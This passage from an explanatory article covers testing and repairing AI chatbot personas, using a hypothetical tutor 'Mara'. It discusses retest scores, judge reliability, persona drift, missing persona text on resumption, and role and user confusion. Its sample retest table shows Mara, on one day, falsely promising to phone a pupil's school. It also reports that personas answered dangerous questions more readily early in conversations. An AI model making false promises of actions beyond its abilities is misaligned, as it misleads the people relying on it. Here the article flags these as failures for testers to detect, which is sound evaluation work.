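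For the last column, Kim and colleagues shuffled the questions and also switched to greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token instead of sampling. Five groups became more consistent and two became less so, but the results don't show how much of each group's change came from the question order and how much from the decoding. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the order, because greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling. A tester who always asks Mara about Leeds first could miss a mistake that appears only when the question comes seventh.

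A retest also gives full marks to a chatbot that wrongly says Cardiff on both days, so the tester must compare each answer with the persona as well. Some answers will also match by chance. A chatbot that chose at random between yes and no would repeat itself half the time, while one that invented a year of birth would almost never do so. A score of 0.55 on a list with several yes-or-no questions therefore overstates the chatbot's consistency.

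### Traits and manner

PICON leaves out speaking style, preferences, values and personality. Kim and colleagues reason that an extrovert can like staying at home without contradiction. Similarly, a dry teacher can be gentle with an upset pupil. But Mara's specification sets the kind of manner it should have, so a tester still needs a way to notice if Mara gushes in Thursday's conversation.

One approach compares how a chatbot describes itself with how it acts. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had each simulated character fill in an 18-item personality questionnaire, then choose between courses of action in 30 everyday situations and answer 18 open questions about its behaviour. Each exercise produced scores from 1 to 5 on six traits, including assertiveness, respectfulness and emotional volatility.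 They measured consistency by correlating the six questionnaire scores with the six scores from each of the other two exercises.

The correlations were high, averaging between 0.74 and 0.92 for 75 well-known characters and public figures, depending on how the researchers had described the character to the model. But a model can be consistent and still portray the character inaccurately. When the model was given only raw dialogue, its behaviour correlated with its self-description at 0.65 to 0.78 and with the personality ratings of an online community at only 0.47 to 0.55. Part of that gap may come from noise in the community's votes, and part from the same model producing both the self-description and the behaviour, since any general habit of answering would raise their agreement. Correlation also ignores absolute level, so a chatbot that rated itself 1, 2 and 3 on three traits but acted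 at 3, 4 and 5 would get a perfect score.

Zhang and colleagues gave the questionnaire five times, with the items in a different order each time. A trait score was identical all five times in 61% of cases, but the largest spread was 2.67 points on a scale four points wide. A tester who adapts the method for Mara should therefore repeat the questionnaire within each day before treating a difference between Monday and Thursday as a change. The tester could also split the test between the two sessions, with the self-description on Monday and the situations on Thursday.

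PRISM, from Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, works on ordinary replies and needs no questionnaire. For each reply, a judge considers what the speaker is trying to do (task framing), how the speaker relates to the listener (interpersonal stance) and how the speaker uses language (linguistic style). On each of these it chooses between three labels written for the particular character. For the stance of a highly agreeable character, label A is warm and accommodating, B is mixed or generic, and C is blunt or hard-edged. PRISM reads the probabilities behind the judge's choice, using the log-score $s_d(y)$ that the judge gives to label $y$ on dimension $d$:

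$$q_d(y)=\frac{e^{s_d(y)}}{\sum_{y'\in\{A,B,C\}}e^{s_d(y')}},\qquad S=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3}q_d(A).$$

Suppose that on Thursday Mara still insists that Sam try first, but now uses hearts and exclamation marks. The judge might give label A a probability of 0.9 for task framing and 0.3 each for stance and style. The overall score would be 0.5, and the separate figures would show the developer that Mara has kept the teaching rule but changed her manner. The method requires access to the judge's probabilities, so it suits open models best.

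A questionnaire may also make a character look steadier than it is in conversation. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, assigned personas to five open models and ran each one five times on surveys, essays, social media posts, single questions and short chats. They measured how scattered the results were with normalised entropy,

$$H=-\frac{\sum_{x\in X}P(x)\log P(x)}{\log|X|},$$

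where $X$ is the set of possible labels, such as introvert and extrovert, and $P(x)$ is the share of replies with label $x$. Five identical labels give 0, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and an even split gives 1. Like a retest score, entropy shows only whether the results agree, so a chatbot that was cheerful every time would score a perfect 0 even if its persona called for gloom.

Surveys, essays and posts gave the most consistent results. In single questions and chats, the models were not significantly more consistent on the traits in their persona than on unassigned traits. Often the trait didn't show, since a question about music gives a character little reason to reveal its politics. The models also tended to sound happy, agreeable and conscientious unless told otherwise, and they struggled to stay antagonistic or careless. These were small and medium-sized models that are now well behind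 the best, but the pattern is a reason to test Mara's dryness in real lessons, because her "dry, brief, unsentimental" persona runs against that default.

### When a model can replace human judges

Most of these methods rely on a model's judgment, and the evidence for trusting it varies with the task. Models do best when they compare plain statements of fact. Kim and colleagues had five people and thirteen models label the same 200 turns for PICON. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement among the people was 0.885. Kim and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its agreement with the people was close to that, at 0.829. Newer or larger models were not always better judges. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.681, and the lowest score, 0.481, came from one of the largest open models.

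Judges are also fairly dependable when a tester averages many verdicts. In *Persona-Pruner*, Kim, Tack and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people and two models to rank the role-playing of five systems. The rank correlation was 0.87, and on average both models put the systems in the same order as the people. When Zhang and colleagues rescored their open answers with two other judges, the correlations changed by only 0.019 on average. Neither result shows that a judge is right about any particular reply, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

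It is much harder to judge replies whose manner is only slightly wrong, and the choice of judge can completely change the result. Li and colleagues tested judges on sets of three cases in which only one reply fitted its profile. The other two were plausible but expressed a different trait, such as an extrovert's reply under an agreeable person's profile. A judge succeeded if it scored the right case above both others. With a five-point rating scale, Llama succeeded 3.9% of the time, Qwen 36.5% and GPT-5.4 44.6%. Three people using the same scale succeeded 75% of the time on a smaller sample. Llama's ratings would therefore be almost useless for comparing two versions of Mara's manner.

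Llama's figure is far below the third that a judge could get by guessing, because ties count as failures and a five-point scale produces many ties. With half credit for ties, and comparing two cases at a time, Llama scored 58.3%, Qwen 71.7%, GPT-5.4 78.9% and the people 90.5%. PRISM raised Llama to 75.9% and Qwen to 80.9%, so its structure helps, but its larger gains on the strict measure (from 3.9% to 60.3% for Llama) come partly from its finer scale. Ratings also shifted when Li and colleagues moved from five points to seven or changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

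Agreement figures can also mislead. In open-ended conversation, Abdulhai and colleagues' judge agreed with people 94.32% of the time on line-to-line consistency but only 49.60% on question-and-answer consistency. The first figure may overstate the judge's ability, because a model that always answered "consistent" would also agree with people often if contradictions were rare. Across all tasks, their results table gives an average agreement of 80.03% between the judge and people and 72.91% among people, while their text gives 76.73% and 69.16%. Reusens and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa, another measure that allows for chance, of 0.68 for personality, mood, occupation and politics, based on 100 examples they labelled by hand.

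For Mara, a model could reasonably check whether two answers name the same city, or compare two software versions over hundreds of lessons. The tester should first label about a hundred replies by hand, including some with real breaches, then keep the same judge, prompt and rating scale throughout. People should still decide whether Thursday's joke sounds like Monday's and read every apparent breach of a safety or honesty rule.

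### A retest sheet for Mara

A developer with only one chatbot to test can do it in an afternoon without a judge. The tester uses a test account, asks Mara ten questions in one session, closes it, and asks them again in a different order in a new session. The test is worth running twice, once with the memory store off and once with it on. With the store off, the persona text alone should keep Mara's fixed features consistent, but forgetting the cat, Bunsen, doesn't count as a failure. With the store on, Mara should remember Bunsen too.

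The answers below are invented, and the memory store is on. "Same" means the two answers have the same meaning, even if the wording differs. A dodge is a failure to answer a question that Mara could have answered. The last column compares Thursday's answer with the specification, so that a mistake Mara makes on both days still counts as a mistake.

| Question or remark | Monday | Thursday | Compared with Monday | Within the specification? |
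|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long did you teach? | Thirty-one years | Thirty-one years | Same | Yes |
| Where did you teach? | A comprehensive in Leeds | A school in Cardiff | Changed | No |
| Will you tell my mum how I'm doing? | Yes, she gets progress reports | Yes | Same | Yes |
| Do you have any pets? | A cat called Bunsen | Bunsen, who has taken to sleeping on the marking | Same | Yes |
| Can you see my exercise book? | No | No, type the question out | Same | Yes |
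| Could you phone my school? | No | I'll ring them tomorrow | Changed | No |
| Are you a real person? | No, I'm an AI | No, I'm an AI tutor | Same | Yes |
| Just give me the answer. | Asks for an attempt first | Gives a hint, then asks for an attempt | Same | Yes |
| Do you like bowling? | Can't stand it | Let's get back to moles | Dodged | Yes |
| I got every question wrong. | One dry remark, then asks to see the first question | Three lines of praise and a row of hearts | Changed | No |

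Mara repeated six of ten answers, a retest score of 0.6. The three breaches matter more than the score because the specification allows no contradiction of a fixed feature. Some breaches also matter more than others, since Sam might never notice the one about Cardiff but could be relying on the phone call.

Ten questions in one pair of sessions give only a rough figure. If they were a random sample of everything Sam might ask, the 95% confidence interval around 0.6 would run from about 0.31 to 0.83. Detecting rare failures takes many more sessions. If Mara promised to phone the school in one session out of ten, a tester who ran five fresh sessions would miss it 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), and would need 29 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Most of these sessions can be limited to the questions about safety, honesty and limits. For the remarks that test manner, a second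 person should score the replies without knowing which day they came from.

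## Finding out why a persona fades and restoring it

A retest can show that Mara gushed on Thursday without showing why. Either of two faults could be responsible, and they would look much the same to Sam. In persona drift, the model still receives the description of a dry retired teacher but follows it less closely as the conversation goes on. In a loss on resumption, the software reopens an old conversation without sending the description, as happened to the agent Paul. A developer who mistakes a loss on resumption for drift could spend a week rewriting a description that the model never receives.

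### Telling drift from a missing persona

The usual explanation for drift is attention decay. Attention is how a model weighs the parts of its input as it composes a reply. When a lesson starts, Mara's description makes up most of that input. Two hours later, it is a few hundred words at the top of a very long transcript, which may outweigh it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) attributes this hypothesis to Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024), who saw significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the model LLaMA-2-70B was talking to itself in those conversations.

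Attention decay doesn't explain what replaces the persona, which may be the default Assistant that developers train into their models. *Attractor States* describes work by Lu and colleagues (2026), who found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity along which the model moves during long conversations. Leins and colleagues add that training tends to reward agreeable replies, which could pull a model away from personas that don't fit social expectations, such as Mara, who is brief, unsentimental and slow to give answers.

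If the persona description is lost when a conversation resumes, the model still receives the earlier messages and may go on imitating them. A Mara without her description could therefore sound right for several replies and then fade, just as she would if she were drifting. Restating the persona helps with both faults, so a successful repair doesn't show which one occurred. A dependable way to tell them apart is to record what the software actually sends with each message. Fraile Navarro found Paul's fault by reading the agent software's source code, then confirmed it with a logging program placed between that software and the model. If the full description is being sent, a tester should also rule out a character that was never stable, using a fresh-session retest like the one Kim and colleagues ran.

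### Long conversations that end in the default voice

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In half of the conversations, an interviewer asked the character about itself. In the other half, a user made ordinary requests taken from real chats, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers then cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut, to measure the effect of length without holding a new conversation for every question.

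An LLM judge scored the replies for knowledge, style and staying in character, and all three scores fell. In the conversations about ordinary requests, replies were significantly worse by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, the decline became significant only in the last rounds. The two kinds of conversation still differed when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared conversations with the same amount of text, so length alone can't explain the decline. A chemistry lesson resembles the request for shortbread much more than it resembles an interview about Mara's life.

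The characters faded into the default model rather than becoming erratic. Their personality scores moved away from the character's known traits and towards the scores of the same model with no persona. By the end, a program that looks for distinctive word patterns found 41% fewer patterns separating the replies with a persona from those without one. Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that a Socratic tutor could similarly slip from asking questions to explaining the answer. Checking the chemistry would not reveal the change, because the explanations might be correct.

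They also found that models followed instructions less well with a persona than without one, and that on general requests this gap narrowed as the character faded. The evidence from general requests is weak, because the judge's agreement with a human rater was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.12). But the personas also did worse overall on a benchmark where a program checks formal requirements, such as using four different conjunctions. Early in the conversation, characters were also more willing than the default model to answer dangerous questions. A developer who strengthens Mara's persona therefore needs to recheck her chemistry and her safety rules.

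Mara's developer would have to change one scoring rule. The study's judge marked characters down for admitting to being an AI, which their prompts forbade, but Mara's specification requires that admission when Sam sincerely asks.

Larger models lost less of their character, but even the largest lost some, and newer models do too. Leins and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judges scored the symptoms visible in the latest messages on a scale from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns. Some of that drop may be normal in conversation, since a real student who has already described losing the homework might also move on, and the experiment had no human students for comparison. The result still matters to anyone who tests Mara on a simulated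 pupil, because if the simulated Sam's confusion about moles fades on its own, Mara will look like a better teacher than she is.

### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. They compared the next-token probabilities of a tested model, $q_t$, with those of a reference model that kept to the user's goal, $p_t$, and modelled the distance between them as

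$$D_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,p_t),\qquad D_{t+1}=D_t+g_t(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the model's systematic tendency to move towards or away from the goal, $\eta_t$ is random variation and $\delta_t$ is the effect of any reminder. To estimate where the distance settles, they fitted the line $D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t$. If $b$ is negative, large distances tend to shrink, and the average change is zero at $D^*=-a/b$. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, $D^*$ was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

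This is encouraging but not conclusive, because one of the two tasks lasted only eight turns. Noisy measurements can also make $b$ negative, since an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. In the ADHD conversations, symptoms were still declining at turn 28. Leins and colleagues suggest that a conversation about a task may keep restating the model's goal, whereas the friend in their experiment never restated the student's condition. Sam's questions would bring up chemistry, but probably not Mara's dry humour.

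### Drift that starts early and survives compaction

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how models drift from the default Assistant during real work, mostly programming. They collected 57 long sessions from 29 donors. To test a session without disturbing it, they copied it partway through, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the drift gap was the average score after filler minus the average after the real session. When asked for its favourite programming language, one model said after the filler that it had no preferences, but chose Python after the real session.

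Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither the company that made a model nor its use of step-by-step reasoning predicted the size of the gap. Compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary, did little to reduce drift. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by only −0.03, which was within the range they had decided in advance to treat as no change.

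The drift did not build up slowly either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, Sonnet 4.6 developed one somewhere between steps 5 and 25, and Opus 4.1 never did. A gap that appears after one step can't be due to a long transcript burying the instructions. Text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real history, which suggests that the models were picking up a manner from the kind of text in their context. This explanation would also fit *Persistent Personas?*, where ordinary requests drew characters towards the Assistant, but neither study tested it directly.

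The size and even the direction of the effect are uncertain. When five judge models scored the full set of sessions, their average gaps ranged from −0.12 to +0.17. They agreed more about which models drifted most. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had a gap of 0.01, so a developer has to test the model that Mara runs on.

One short anchor, a restatement of the persona that brings the model back into character, largely reversed the drift. It was about 78 tokens long and appeared once, late in the conversation. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then gave an example of answering with a single computer command. In a ten-session comparison using Claude Sonnet 5, the anchor raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Exchanges in the same format on unrelated topics, such as converting kilometres to metres, raised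 it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so an orderly interruption of any kind accounted for part of the gain. Giving the anchor's instructions twice, without the example, raised the score slightly more, to 2.99.

The test also favored the anchor, which includes a statement that the model has no preferences and appeared shortly before a question about its preferences. Mara's developer couldn't reuse the anchor's wording, because it restores the Assistant and would push Mara further out of character. Putting a short, explicit restatement of the persona near the end of the input is more likely to work for Mara.

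### A persona that only seems to come back

Fraile Navarro first suspected that Paul had drifted because a long run of regular automated check-ins from the agent's software had displaced the persona. But in 46 trials with the persona text in place, including a replay of the original conversation, Paul never failed. Fraile Navarro then varied the number of check-ins from 1 to 15 and whether the software sent the persona on every turn or only on the first. None of the 20 sessions that received the persona on every turn failed, but 37 of the 40 that received it only on the first turn did. All ten of those with a single check-in failed, and more check-ins didn't make failure more likely.

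A session counted as a failure if the agent answered the user with the code meant for check-ins, failed to recognise that the user was writing to it, or treated Paul as someone else. When the user objected, ordinary conversation resumed in 13 of the 37 failed sessions. As those recovered agents mostly still identified as Claude when asked who was speaking, the way Fraile Navarro sorted their answers matters:

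| Who says "I" | How the reply treats the other identity | Example | Recovered agents | Agents that always had the persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | Doesn't mention the model | "I'm Paul" (constructed) | 0 | 0 |
| Paul | Describes the model as the machinery underneath | Paul, with Opus 4.5 "under the hood" | 1 | 17 |
| Claude | Describes Paul as a label or role | Claude, with "Paul" as the bot's name | 4 | 0 |
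| Claude | Doesn't accept Paul as itself | "I'm Claude" | 13 | 0 |

The recovered column includes sessions from a larger repeat of the experiment. The table uses Fraile Navarro's revised scheme. The original rules were unclear about how to count replies that mentioned both names, and the three model coders that applied them counted from 6 to all 17 of the agents with a persona as Paul. Under the revised scheme, the coders agreed on every reply. Revising a scheme after seeing the data can introduce bias, but recovered agents and agents with a persona also differed clearly under the original rules, whichever coder scored them.

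In a small follow-up, the user's greeting left out the name Paul, and none of ten agents without the persona text showed any visible problem. When asked, all ten identified themselves as Claude. A friendly reply to Sam's "hi" is therefore no evidence that Mara is back. Sending the persona text again prevented the failure in ten out of ten sessions and restored Paul in five other conversations where the persona had already disappeared.

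### Remembering the course of a relationship

A chatbot restored to its character may still have lost track of what happened in earlier conversations. In *Best Friends, Not Forever*, Wu (2026) tested character and memory of events separately in an audit of AI companions called ANCHOR, unrelated to the reminders of the same name. The audit covered 2,008 conversations with 27 personas and four models, under nine interaction schedules and three memory settings. One part used a 102-item questionnaire and judgments of individual turns to check whether the companion still behaved as its character. The other used 110 questions about the course of past conversations.

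The models answered an average of 44.4% of the questions about past conversations correctly. Recall of the user's state was close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. No memory setting or way of supplying context consistently fixed either the character or the recall. Questionnaire results did not match how companions behaved from turn to turn, and they depended on which evaluator scored them.

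All of the conversations were synthetic. This let Wu control what happened in each one, but it means the percentages don't measure how often real users encounter these failures. Sam, for example, might mention Friday's test again without being asked, or correct Mara when she gets the date wrong. Still, a developer who has repaired Mara's manner needs to test separately whether she remembers Sam.

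### What the repairs gain and cost

These studies used different scales, so the gains below can't be ranked against one another except within the experiment by Leins and colleagues.

| Repair | Measured gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send the persona in the system prompt on every turn | Failures in 0 of 20 sessions, against 37 of 40 (Fraile Navarro) | The full text every time; about 17,000 characters for Paul's persona and related instructions |
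| Restate the whole persona at intervals | Decline 35–38% slower (Leins and colleagues) | The full text, typically three or four times in 28 turns |
| Give a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona | Decline 22–27% slower (Leins and colleagues) | Very little text |
| Correct the particular behaviour that has changed | Decline 87% slower (Leins and colleagues) | Four judges scoring every four turns, and another model to write the correction |
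| Insert one anchor with an example | Score up from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3 (Ding and colleagues) | About 78 tokens, once |

When a persona is lost because a conversation resumes without its text, sending the text on every turn removes the cause. The developers of OpenClaw, the agent software involved, have since made this the default. Repairs for drift are less complete. Even with specific corrections, the simulated student's symptom score fell from 26.6 to 18.9. Most of that drop came in the first eight turns, before any correction could take effect, so correcting earlier might have preserved more of the persona.

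The 87% figure probably overstates the method's effect as well, because the model that wrote the corrections saw the judges' ratings on all 18 symptoms, and the same judges then used the same symptoms to measure the result. Leins and colleagues also call the finding exploratory, because they tried specific corrections only when a monitor had detected drift, never on a fixed schedule.

Monitoring for drift and restating the persona only when it appeared worked no better overall than restating it after turns 8, 16 and 24, and it led to more interruptions. This is plausible, since a monitor can act only after the persona has slipped. Each reminder in this experiment also stayed in the model's context for only one reply. With full restatements on the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.82 points between measurements with a restatement in between and fell by an average of 5.19 between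 those without one, though the second figure includes the steep early decline. Ding and colleagues left their anchor in the conversation, and its effect was still strong about 100 messages later.

Full restatements had a significant effect on the milder of the two ADHD personas and short reminders did not, though a direct comparison of the two methods was inconclusive. Dry humour is also a subtle trait, so Mara's developer has some reason to begin with the full description.

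Another approach is to refresh the persona from memory. In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a digital twin, a chatbot that imitates a particular user. It combines a regularly refreshed anchor with working, episodic and semantic memory. They report that, for most of the models they tested, this system stayed closer to its persona over 100 turns than a fixed prompt did. They compared the whole system with a prompt, so the result doesn't show what the refreshed anchor contributes on its own.

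Lin and colleagues also let the twin's conversations update its profile, which makes sense for a person who changes but would be risky for Mara. If she gushed on Thursday and the software saved "warm and enthusiastic" to describe her manner, every later refresh would reinforce the mistake. Her fixed features should always come from the original specification, and the memory store should supply only details that may change, such as Bunsen's habits and Sam's progress.

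### Finding the fault in Mara

Suppose the software reopens Monday's conversation on Thursday, and an hour into the lesson Mara's replies start to include hearts. The developer can run tests on copies of the conversation so that Sam never sees them.

1. Find the exact input behind the first gushing reply and look for Mara's description. If it is missing or cut short, change the software to send it in full every time. Carry on with the other checks, because the conversation may have drifted too.
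2. Ask a copy, "Who am I talking to right now?" "Mara, an AI tutor" is a pass. "I'm an AI assistant, and Mara is the tutor's name" is a fail, however well the lesson seems to be going.
3. Open a new session with the description and no history, and tell Mara, "I got every question wrong." If she gushes here as well, the description is too weak or the model can't hold the character. Reminders would only hide the problem.
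4. If the new session is suitably dry, cut Thursday's conversation at several points and make the same remark after each cut. Repeat the remark after filler of equal length, to see whether the content of the lesson matters or only the amount of text.
5. Try repairs on further copies, several times each: the full description, a two-sentence reminder, and a specific correction such as "Make one dry remark, then ask to see the first question." Include an unrelated instruction as a placebo. Keep the cheapest repair that clearly beats it, and count how many replies the effect lasts.
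6. With the repair in place, test the fixed features again, especially honesty, safety and the rule about letting Sam try first.

If every input includes Mara's description, and she is dry in the new session but the praise begins around the fortieth exchange, she has drifted. The developer might then restate the description every twenty exchanges, starting well before the fortieth. If the description disappears when the software reopens Monday's conversation, the developer should fix that and repeat the test before adding reminders.

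## Testing whether the chatbot knows who it is talking to

Even after the chatbot resumes its Mara persona, it can still greet the mother as Sam. Testing user recognition takes four separate checks because a chatbot can be wrong about which speaker "I" refers to, who is present, what role that person has, or which of that person's statements are still true.

| Check | Test | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
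| Which speaker is "I" | Sam writes, "I've got a test on Friday and I'm dreading it. You?" | Mara says she is dreading her test too |
| Which person is present | The mother opens the shared account and asks, "What did I get wrong last time?" | Mara lists Sam's mistakes with moles as if the mother had made them |
| What role that person has | The mother says who she is and asks how the lessons are going | Mara sets her a practice question, or repeats something Sam said in confidence |
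| What is still true | Sam gives Friday as the test date on Monday, says on Wednesday that it has moved to Tuesday, and asks for a revision plan on Thursday | The plan ends on Friday |

Role confusion means that the chatbot mistakes its partner's identity for its own, or one user's identity for another's. To detect this, the tester has to record who typed each message.

### Taking the partner's identity

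In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) counted how often a chatbot confused itself with its partner. They trained BlenderBot, a dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters, on conversations from a fantasy role-playing game. Crowdworkers then chatted with it in character and marked its mistakes as they went. In one example, the model was playing a kitchen helper begging a hunter for meat, but it pleaded that it was "just a poor hunter".

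The annotators found a mistaken identity in 6.45% of the model's replies, compared with 1.34% of human replies. But 35.1% of conversations with the model contained at least one such mistake. If every reply has the same independent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in six or seven replies is

$$1-(1-0.0645)^6=33\%,\qquad 1-(1-0.0645)^7=37\%.$$

Conversations in the game's dataset average about 13 utterances, or six or seven per speaker, so the two figures are consistent without assuming that most of the mistakes occurred in a few conversations. A lesson with Mara might have forty replies, and at the same rate per reply, 93% of such lessons would include a mistake. A tester should therefore report both the rate per reply and the length of the session.

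BlenderBot could read only the last 128 tokens, so the description of its character might be cut off. Shuster and colleagues extended this limit to 1,024 tokens, enough for every description and conversation in the dataset, but the model did no better. It made mistakes in 7.35% of replies and 38.4% of conversations. These rates were higher than with the shorter limit, but with 100 conversations per model, the increase could be chance. The best results came from making the model attend to the character details again as it wrote, then having a classifier choose the candidate reply that best fitted the character, which reduced mistakes to 2.23% of replies and 14.7% of conversations.

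### Whether current models still do it

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models recognise their own messages. They labelled the same text as the model's own message, a user's message or a system message, and asked the model who had written it. Only seven of 25 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, recognised the messages labelled as their own. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Six more models represented their own messages differently inside the network but didn't use that difference to answer. The other twelve neither recognised their own messages nor represented them differently. The message opened the conversation in this test, which is unusual for a chatbot's message. When it instead answered a user's request,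 five of 17 models recognised it.

The other models wouldn't necessarily tell Sam they had a test on Friday, because most replies don't depend on who wrote what. The models that Li and colleagues closely examined answered questions about a message's content correctly at least 93% of the time, whatever its label. Problems are more likely when the answer depends on who wrote the message, so the tester could ask Mara, "Which of us suggested starting with question 3?"

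Models confuse roles far more visibly when they talk to each other. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer agent and a seller agent. In one, the agent booking a hotel room began to talk as if it were the hotel. The rate of such failures ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the setting. Reasoning models averaged 32.8%, and increasing their reasoning effort made almost no difference. The failure tended to appear after seven or more turns, and customer agents were more prone to it than seller agents. About 93% of all conversations still ended in a completed deal, so a tester who checked only whether the deal was completed would have missed the failure.

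Shekkizhar and colleagues think such a failure is unlikely with a human partner, who would normally correct it. Their results therefore matter most for tests with a simulated Sam, who might begin explaining moles to Mara. *SPASM* (2026) suggests a possible cause. If both models receive a shared transcript with the same labels, one of them may receive its partner's messages labelled as its own. The developer should relabel the transcript from each model's point of view. None of this work measures how often a current chatbot takes over a human partner's identity, and the 2021 rates are too old to estimate Mara's.

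### Two people taking turns with one assistant

*AFA* (Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when several people share a voice assistant. Its system, the Adaptive Friend Agent, identifies the speaker by voice, then retrieves that person's profile and past conversations. The test data were synthetic. GPT-4o extracted 133 user profiles from Multi-Session Chat, and another model wrote 58,289 question-and-reply pairs to match those profiles.

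For the main test, the researchers paired users with distinct profiles and alternated their questions. User A asked something, then user B did, and then A followed up on A's earlier question. Fifteen pairs with ten questions per person gave 300 turns. In the baseline condition, GPT-4o received one mixed history and no profiles. In the other two conditions, it received the right person's history and profile. The profile stayed fixed in one condition and changed during the conversation in the other.

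The score, Persona Attribution Accuracy (PAA), uses a measure of similarity in meaning, $\mathrm{sim}$. For a reply $y$, a reference reply $y_{\text{ref}}$ and a profile $p$,

$$\mathrm{lift}(y,p)=\mathrm{sim}(y,p)-\mathrm{sim}(y_{\text{ref}},p).$$

Subtracting the reference is meant to remove the effect of the topic, since any answer about cooking will resemble a cook's profile. PAA is the share of $N$ replies with more lift towards the correct user's profile, $p_c$, than towards the wrong user's, $p_w$:

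$$\mathrm{PAA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\left[\mathrm{lift}(y_i,p_c)>\mathrm{lift}(y_i,p_w)\right].$$

PAA was 35.7% in the baseline, 60.3% with the speaker identified and a fixed profile, and 61.3% with a profile that changed. Al-Ratrout and colleagues conclude that identifying the speaker is the critical step, but the baseline also lacked a profile. When the system had to build a profile from scratch, PAA reached only 41% after 20 turns. Identifying the user seems to help little until the system has stored something useful about them.

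Not all of the remaining 38.7% of replies (about 116 of 300) gave one person another's details. The reference replies came from a model that had the correct user's profile, so a reply counts as correct only if it favours that user by more than the reference does. Suppose a reference reply has a similarity of 0.50 to Sam's profile and 0.20 to the mother's, and a bland reply scores 0.35 and 0.15. The lifts are −0.15 for Sam and −0.05 for the mother, so PAA would count the bland reply as an error even if it contained nothing about her.

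This may also help explain why the baseline scored below 50%, which the researchers treat as chance. They attribute the low score to drift towards the wrong user, and that was partly the cause. For example, a rock music fan who asked about clothes received advice about pastel hair and floral make-up, taken from the other person's conversation about dyeing hair for Easter. But PAA can't distinguish that kind of mistake from a generic answer that would suit anyone. The distinction would matter in Sam's home, because a detail leaked from someone else's conversation could start an argument, while a generic answer would only be slightly disappointing.

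The score also leaves out wrong matches, because the test always supplied the correct person's profile. In a real home, misidentifying the speaker would add to the errors. A tester can measure leaks more directly by giving Sam and the mother a few clearly different facts, alternating their messages, and counting the replies that use the other person's facts.

### Finding out who is there

A login is the simplest way to identify a user, and it works if each person has their own. Sam and the mother share an account, so the software has to ask who is using it, recognise a voice, or guess.

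*Alquist 4.0* is an early example of a system that asked. Konrád, Pichl and colleagues (2021), in *Alquist 4.0*, built the chatbot for Amazon's Echo speakers, which gave it an ID for the device but not for the person. It opened each conversation in one of three ways:

- **First session on the device.** It asked for the user's name and created a long-term profile.
- **Earlier session, no saved name.** It asked whether they had talked before. "Yes" restored the old profile and "no" created a new one. Either way, it then asked for a name.
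- **Earlier session, saved name.** It asked the user to confirm the name. It kept the profile if this was the person from the last session and created a new one otherwise.

A separate short-term profile held the topics of the current conversation and was blank at the start of each session.

The procedure has two weaknesses in a household like Sam's. Anyone who says "yes" to having talked before gets the old profile. Also, as Konrád and colleagues describe the procedure, the chatbot checks only for the person from the last session. If Sam used it on Monday and the mother on Wednesday, Sam would get a new, empty profile on Thursday. Mara's developer should keep every profile and search all of them for the name the user gives.

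A chatbot that recognizes voices doesn't have to ask users who they are. The Adaptive Friend Agent turns speech into a list of numbers that represents the voice, compares it with the stored voices, and creates a new user if none is close enough. It identified all 50 test recordings correctly, but these were synthetic speech from only five artificial voices. Even if real voices were no harder to identify, this result would be compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. Relatives who sound alike, or a television in the background, could raise the error rate. *Homebot* (2026) describes a home assistant that treats voice as an optional signal and separates what the household shares, such as schedules and device names, from what belongs to one member. Its store of each member's long-term preferences was still only planned.

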